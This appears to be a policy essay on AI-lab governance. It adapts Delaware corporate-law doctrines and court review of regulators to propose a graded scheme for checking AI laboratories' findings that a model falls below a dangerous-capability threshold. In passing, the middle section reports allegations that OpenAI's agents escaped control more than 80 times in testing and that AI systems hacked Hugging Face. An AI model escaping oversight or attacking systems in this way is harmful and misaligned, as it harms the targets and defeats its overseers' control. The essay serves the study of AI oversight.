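The people who approve the finding should not stand to gain from it. This reverses Delaware's preference for directors who own shares, and Fried and Reiter give a reason to worry about that reversal. They studied directors and trustees whom investors can't readily control and whose job is to put a mission ahead of profit. Unilever accepted a board of this kind when it bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000. In 2021 the board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever's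 shares lost billions in value during the dispute that followed, and Unilever then gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream indefinitely.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors removed Altman partly over safety concerns. He returned, and several of the researchers thought to care most about safety later left. Fried and Reiter conclude that people who answer to nobody can harm both investors and their own mission.

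Two companies are a small sample, and Fried and Reiter concede that the directors' real motives are uncertain. Their warning applies most strongly to bodies with open-ended missions. A committee that decides only whether the evidence rules out the crossing of a threshold has less room to pursue its own causes, and outsiders can judge its published reasons against that threshold. It would still need fixed terms and some way to remove a member who neglects the work.

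The power to refuse needs the least adjustment, because a release could depend on a committee's approval just as a merger can.

Committing before the results are known also transfers well to AI. *M&F Worldwide* required a controller to promise both a committee and a shareholder vote before bargaining began. Similarly, before it sees any scores, a laboratory could fix its threshold, tests, warning scores and minimum elicitation effort, and name the people who will decide. OpenAI already sets some warning scores in advance, but a rule requiring all these commitments would also have prevented its late interpretation of the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

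A fixed plan can become outdated when a model has an unexpected ability. The laboratory could be free to add tests after the first results, but it would need the committee's consent to drop a test or change how it interprets the threshold.

Finally, the burden of proof can depend on the procedure, as it did under *Lynch*. A laboratory whose interested officers made the finding alone would have to show that the evidence rules out a crossing, while one that used an independent committee could face a lighter burden. Section 144 now goes further and largely shields a deal that the right people have approved. The same protection would be too generous for capability findings, because an honest committee can still miss an ability that the testers failed to draw out.

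### Is corporate law the wrong tool?

Someone who agrees with Laster could reply that the comparison rests on a wrong diagnosis of the problem. Governments control a factory's pollution by setting a limit, imposing a tax or making the factory pay for the damage, not by having independent directors approve its chimney. A laboratory's directors are already fulfilling their duties under corporate law, and new directors with the same duties would do much the same. Even a disinterested committee, if it served the shareholders, would clear a model with up to a 20% chance of being dangerous.

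Such a committee might even do harm by persuading legislators that the problem is under control. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted as board members to remove Altman in 2023, wrote in an article quoted by TIME that self-regulation without external oversight "will end up unenforceable". Delaware's recent history also supports this argument, since the state relaxed its rules within a year of *Match*, when some companies were threatening to leave.

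The critics are right that outsiders should be owed a duty, and that a legislature is the best source of one. But regulation doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Gujarat had legal limits on pollution, yet auditors chosen by the factories failed to report most breaches of the limit for soot and dust. SB 53 and the European code also depend on assessments that the laboratories largely control. A legislature that adopted the public's 2% cut-off would still have to decide who estimates the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, what they must see, and who loses if the evidence is unclear. Delaware's courts have worked on those questions for decades, and a statute can use their answers without leaving enforcement to shareholders. If the statute applied wherever a laboratory sold its models, the laboratory couldn't escape it by incorporating in another state.

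A laboratory can change its directors' duties through its charter without waiting for a statute. Laster's opinion describes several ways to do this, and OpenAI's rule on safety and security is a working example. But a charter binds only the company that adopts it. Fried and Reiter expect few other companies to give such power to people whom investors can't remove, and they warn that less restricted rivals would rush to take any profitable opportunity that a careful laboratory gave up.

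## Who should review a finding, and how strictly

It matters less who makes a finding if someone with the power to reject it can test it afterwards. A laboratory's staff will try harder if they expect an outsider to repeat their work, and the outsider may catch an honest mistake before it does harm. Delaware's courts rely on this kind of check when they let people with a conflict of interest decide.

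A reviewer usually starts from the testers' file, which can't show an ability that a weak test failed to reveal. A reviewer of capability findings therefore needs the power to order another test.

### The possible reviewers

A court can make people answer questions under oath and can block a release, but it has no technical staff and must wait for somebody to sue. A regulator can employ specialists and act before a release, though it may want a negative finding too. A state attorney general can demand documents and sue on the public's behalf.

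An insurer examines a laboratory before selling it a policy, and again when a claim arrives. The insurer has more reason to be strict the second time, because it can often refuse to pay if the laboratory's application misdescribed its tests. That gives the laboratory a good reason to describe them accurately. But if the insurer refuses to pay, the victims have to rely on whatever money the laboratory has left.

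*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risk while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed California's example. But California's biggest attempt at verification so far, Attorney General Rob Bonta's 16 November lawsuit against OpenAI, relies on the state's older unfair-competition and nuisance laws. SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

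The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public of constant oversight while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The office announced a subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026). The office alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on any of this, but the alleged response suggests that the power to demand documents doesn't guarantee quick access to them.

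Bonta wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. It would take 40,000 violations to reach the $200 million that a positive finding cost the laboratory in the earlier example. That many is possible because California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled.

The bigger problem is that lawsuits are slow. This one came about four months after the attack, while OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first suspecting that it was over the Critical threshold. Attorneys general also choose their own targets. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, but over harm to ChatGPT's users, and asked for limits on collecting children's data (Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026)). Attorneys general are therefore well suited to punishing misleading findings, but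 not to checking every finding before release.

### *Zapata* and the judge's own judgment

In June 1975 William Maldonado, a shareholder in Zapata Corporation, sued ten of its directors and officers on the company's behalf. He accused them of changing a stock option plan to save themselves tax at the company's expense. Four years later the board appointed two new outside directors, formed them into a committee and declared that their decision on the lawsuit would be final. Within about three months the committee decided that the company should drop the lawsuit.

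If a shareholder could always continue a lawsuit over the committee's objection, one person could drag a company through years of worthless litigation. If the committee's decision were final, directors accused of wrongdoing could choose who judged them. New York's highest court accepted the second risk in 1979. Its judges check whether the committee is independent and followed a proper procedure, but don't question its reasons. Nevada adopted New York's rule in 2017.

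In *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981), the Delaware Supreme Court took a middle course with two steps. First, the company must prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith, investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds for its conclusion. The judge presumes none of this and can let the shareholder question the committee about it. If the company fails on any point, the lawsuit continues. The Stanford professors in *Oracle* failed at this step.

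At the second step, the judge may apply the court's "own independent business judgment" and let the lawsuit continue even if the committee did everything right. The judge can also attach conditions to a dismissal. The court added this step because the committee's members were judging fellow directors who had appointed them, and members who pass every formal test of independence can still sympathize with a colleague.

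A committee that clears a model is in a similar position, because its decision can end the matter before anyone outside has examined the evidence. In *Kaplan v. Wyatt* (1984), the first case the Delaware Court of Chancery decided under *Zapata*, Chancellor Grover Brown was uneasy that the procedure could put a shareholder out of court before he had any chance to gather evidence for his claim. Brown also found that it added at least three hearings, and he doubted that it saved companies money. Committees asked for many months to investigate, while shareholders thought 60 to 90 days was enough.

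This kind of review isn't much quicker today. Carvana, which sells used cars online, formed a committee in August 2022 to examine claims that its controlling shareholders had bought shares too cheaply. Nineteen months later, the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted the committee's recommendation to drop the case (*In re Carvana Co. Stockholders Litigation*, 2024). *Zapata*'s questions would suit a capability finding well, but someone would have to answer them in weeks.

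### How courts review a regulator's finding

If a public authority made the finding, a laboratory could challenge it in court. American judges treat a regulator's reading of the law very differently from its findings of fact, and that difference grew in 2024.

The case behind the change was about who pays for observers on fishing boats. A federal agency wanted observers on half the trips made by certain herring boats, to collect data for managing the fishery. If the agency didn't supply one, the boat's owner had to hire a government-certified observer at up to $710 a day, which the agency thought could cut the owner's annual returns by as much as 20%. The statute expressly made some other fleets pay but didn't mention this one. Lower courts sided with the agency under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, which required judges to accept a regulator's reasonable reading of an unclear statute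 even if they would have read it differently.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still consider the regulator's view. Under an older decision that the court discussed, its weight depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) traces the new rule to the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions.

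Courts still review findings of fact much less strictly. A judge can overturn one only if substantial evidence doesn't support it, according to a decision alert on Mondaq. The Supreme Court reinforced this deference in May 2025, when it ruled 8–0 that a lower court had not deferred enough to the agency that approved a railway in Utah, according to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025).

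A capability finding raises questions of both fact and statutory interpretation. Whether a model completed 55 of 100 tasks is a question of fact, and a regulator that ran a careful test would probably win in court. Whether a score counts if the model had 64 helper agents may depend on what the statute means by an ability, and a judge could decide that without deferring to the regulator. Congress could avoid the problem by defining the required elicitation or expressly letting the regulator define it. It should also state whether a laboratory has to pay for an outside evaluator, since the herring boats' owners spent years in court over much the same question.

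Judges would defer to a regulator's negative finding as readily as to a positive one, and probably nobody could challenge a negative one in court. Federal courts hear only concrete disputes, so a laboratory whose product the regulator blocked could sue, but a person with a tiny chance of dying in some future attack most likely couldn't. A regulator that hears only from laboratories' lawyers may learn over time to avoid positive findings.

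### A graded scheme

Delaware puts the burden of proof on a company whose committee wants to end a lawsuit, while American courts usually put it on whoever challenges a regulator. The difference makes sense if review should be stricter when the people deciding have more at stake. *What's in a Name?*, a law review note written after *Zapata*, proposed a similar approach for company directors, in which judges would keep a single rule but demand more proof as signs of a conflict of interest grew.

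The scheme below applies that idea to negative findings. It is a new proposal drawn from the Delaware cases, and no legislature, court or laboratory has adopted it. A small public panel with its own technical staff reviews the findings, and a court hears appeals.

| How the laboratory reached its negative finding | Who must prove what | What the panel does |
|---|---|---|
| Interested staff decided alone | The laboratory must prove that the evidence rules out a crossing | Judges the finding afresh, with a new test |
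| An independent committee approved it, or an independent evaluator confirmed it | The laboratory must prove independence, good faith and reasonable grounds | Checks those points, then may apply its own judgment |
| Both did, and the laboratory promised both before testing began | A challenger must show a disqualifying tie, a concealed fact or a departure from the plan | Otherwise lets the finding stand |

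The middle row comes from *Zapata*, and the last row takes its early promise from *M&F Worldwide*. A committee would qualify only if it could refuse a release, and an evaluator only if it had enough access and time to run its own tests. If the evaluator found the ability, the laboratory couldn't count that evaluator as a safeguard, because it wouldn't have confirmed that the ability was absent. If the committee cleared the model anyway, it would have to answer the evaluator's result in writing.

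### One model with two scores

Suppose a laboratory's policy treats a model as over the threshold if it can complete 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The laboratory's staff find that the model completes 44. An outside evaluator gives the model more attempts and better tools, and finds that it completes 55.

Both numbers can be right, because the evaluator tried harder. If the threshold refers to what the model *can* do, the higher score is better evidence unless it is flawed.

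The laboratory might reply that the evaluator marked the answers too generously. The panel could check that within days, and if six of the 55 successes turned out to be false, the score would fall to 49%. Or the laboratory might argue that no real attacker would have the evaluator's tools. That objection is harder to settle, because the answer depends on which attackers the threshold is meant to cover.

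In the table, an outside test is assumed to take four weeks, a committee one week each time it meets on the matter, and a public authority 45 days, as in the AI Safety Board bill that the Senate blocked. The panel is assumed to take six weeks to judge a finding afresh, after its own outside test, or three weeks to apply the lighter test. Time is counted from when the laboratory has its 44% result, and the release waits for the decision.

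| Who decides | Who must prove what | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | A critic must show after release that the report was misleading | Negative, at 44% | None |
| Independent directors, relying on the staff | Staff must satisfy the directors | Negative, at 44% | 1 week |
| Independent directors, who order an outside test | Staff must explain away the 55% | Probably positive | 6 weeks |
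| Outside evaluator | Laboratory must show that the 55% is wrong | Positive | 4 weeks |
| Public authority that can block a release | Depends on the statute | Positive if it tests as hard as the evaluator | About 6 weeks, plus any appeal |
| Scheme: staff alone | Laboratory must rule out a crossing | Positive | 10 weeks |
| Scheme: committee clears the model despite the 55% | Laboratory must show that the committee had reasonable grounds | Positive, unless the committee has a good answer to the 55% | 8 weeks |
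| Scheme: both safeguards, promised early | Nobody, because the finding is positive | Positive | 5 weeks |

Most of the difference between the rows comes from whether anyone runs the second test. In the first two arrangements no one does, so the 55% result is never produced and the finding is negative.

The burden of proof matters when the panel has both scores and still can't decide. Suppose it thinks the argument about attackers' tools could go either way. If the staff decided alone, the laboratory loses, because it hasn't ruled out a crossing. If an independent committee considered the argument and gave sensible reasons for accepting it, the laboratory passes the first step of the lighter test. The panel could still reject the finding at the second step, but it probably wouldn't when the argument is so evenly balanced.

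If the evaluator had measured 47%, it would have confirmed the negative finding. With the committee's approval and one more week for a deferential review, the laboratory could release the model after six weeks. A laboratory that used neither safeguard would wait ten weeks. A laboratory could shorten the six weeks further by committing to an evaluator before testing, because the evaluator could then work alongside the staff.

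### Should one safeguard be enough?

Since 2025, Delaware has let a single safeguard fully protect most conflicted deals. The scheme is stricter, because one safeguard only makes the test lighter, but a legislature could reasonably copy Delaware and treat one committee or one evaluator as sufficient.

The best argument against requiring both an evaluator's signature and the directors' approval for every negative finding is the shortage of skilled evaluators, who would spend much of their time on minor updates. Each side may also be less careful because it relies on the other. Directors may approve a finding because an evaluator has signed it, while the evaluator may soften a paragraph expressing doubt because the directors will make the final decision. With a single body in charge, everyone knows whom to blame. A laboratory that has to satisfy two bodies will also release useful products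 later, including tools for people who defend computer systems.

One argument for requiring review by both a committee and an evaluator is that they fail in different ways. A committee can stop a release but may not know what the testers left out, while an evaluator may know exactly that but have no power to stop the release. If review by one is enough, the laboratory will also choose whichever it expects to be easier.

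Suppose a committee would stop 50% of the wrong negative findings that reach it, and an evaluator would stop 40%. If a laboratory can choose between them, it picks the evaluator, and 60% get through. If it needs approval from both, and they make their mistakes independently, 30% get through. But a committee that knows only what the evaluator tells it will repeat most of the evaluator's mistakes, so close to 60% could still get through. Adding a committee is worthwhile mainly if its members gather some of their own evidence, for instance by questioning the testers.

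Delaware's exception for going-private deals is a useful guide. These deals still need two approvals, and they are among the hardest decisions for a small shareholder to undo. Releasing a model's weights is even harder to undo, since nobody can recall the copies. Two safeguards seem right for such a release, for the first model of a new generation, and for any model that scores close to a threshold. One is probably enough for a modest update that scores far below the threshold.

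### Who starts a review, and what they may see

Maldonado could start his case because a shareholder has a right to sue on the company's behalf. No member of the public has a similar right to challenge a finding. In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, but it had no power to make the company hand over test results.

A law could give more people the right to ask for a review. Employees who know about a weak test and evaluators who disagree with the laboratory are best placed to use it. Rivals also know the subject, but they would have a motive to delay a competitor, so the panel should be able to reject a poorly supported request within days.

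Some reviews should begin without a request, because the most worrying findings may be ones that nobody outside the laboratory has heard of. The panel could automatically examine any model that scored within ten percentage points of a threshold, which would include the one at 44%. A laboratory might then stop testing when a model's score reached 39%. To discourage this, the rule would also have to cover models whose predecessors came close.

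The panel's members could read the full file on the laboratory's premises, under the same supervision as an outside evaluator. A challenger can't have that access, since the file may contain instructions for an attack, and so can't argue about the evidence. In some national security cases, Britain appoints a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who reads the secret material and argues for the excluded side. A technical expert could do the same for a challenger. The panel could publish its reasons, including how many attempts the testers allowed, but leave out the tasks themselves.

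### What a reviewer can do before release

In ordinary federal permit cases, a court that finds a mistake can leave the permit in force while the agency reconsiders its decision. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* reports that, in the railway case, the Supreme Court accepted that a violation doesn't always require a court to set the agency's decision aside. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expects more projects to go ahead as a result, even when a court finds an error.

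That may be tolerable for a railway, which takes years to build. A new model can reach millions of people in a day, and an attacker needs only a few hours with it. A model's release should instead wait while a serious doubt remains.

During the review, the panel could let the laboratory release the model immediately with all the safeguards that a positive finding would require, then relax them if the review upholds the negative finding. Vetted defenders could have fuller access, as they did with Astra. This is close to *Zapata*'s power to attach conditions, and it makes a long review much less of a burden on the laboratory. It wouldn't help with a model whose weights the laboratory intends to publish, because users can strip out the safeguards. The panel would also need the power to restrict internal use, since one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

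Correcting a wrong finding isn't enough alone to discourage the next one. In the earlier example, a laboratory whose model had a 10% chance of being over the threshold came out $100 million ahead by clearing it. Suppose a review before release rejects half of such findings, and a rejected laboratory only has to do what a positive finding would have required. The laboratory still gains $50 million on average by trying to clear the model. To make the attempt unprofitable, a rejection would have to cost it more than $100 million beyond those requirements. If the panel rejected 80% of such findings, the extra cost would only have to be more than $25 million.

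SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below either figure. Besides larger fines, the panel could take away the lighter treatment and require a laboratory that lost a review to prove its findings in full for the next two years, which would be expensive at ten weeks a model. Honest laboratories will lose some reviews too, so the panel should reserve this penalty for findings that lacked reasonable grounds.

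### How deference turns into box-ticking

*Carvana* illustrates how companies learn what to produce, since lawyers advising the next committee will know from the case roughly what to aim for. The committee's lawyers collected more than 100,000 pages of documents and interviewed 16 witnesses, and the committee issued a 170-page report. The judge, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, noted that this compared favourably with investigations the court had upheld before. One earlier committee had reviewed more than 110,000 documents and interviewed 22 people, and another had reviewed more than 249,000 documents and interviewed 14.

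Both members of Carvana's committee had voted for the share sale they were investigating. They picked their lawyers from two firms that management had suggested, and had trouble remembering details when the shareholders' lawyers questioned them. One had asked for minimal involvement. McCormick considered each of these objections and found none undermined the investigation. She may well have been right, since the report was thorough and the claims looked weak. She also regarded *Zapata*'s second step as essential, although other judges have treated it as optional. But she applied it in about a paragraph, relying mostly on her conclusions from the first step.

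Courts sometimes refuse to accept a committee's decision. In 2020 a new committee at the office-rental company WeWork tried to withdraw a lawsuit that an earlier committee had brought, and the court refused. Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Zapata To Assess New Board* explains that this was partly because the new committee hadn't shown that its investigation and conclusions were reasonable. The committee had not investigated the claims themselves, which was easy to spot. One badly chosen set of tools would be much harder to spot in a capability finding with thousands of pages of test results, because the file would look complete.

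A panel that checks only whether the laboratory followed its plan will reward good documentation, even when the testing missed a dangerous capability. It could instead randomly select one in five of the findings that earned deference and examine them as strictly as if staff with a stake in the result had decided alone. It could do this after release, without holding up sales, to avoid punishing laboratories that used both safeguards. The panel would need its own evaluators for the retests, and it should publish how often they found a capability that both the committee and the first evaluator had missed.
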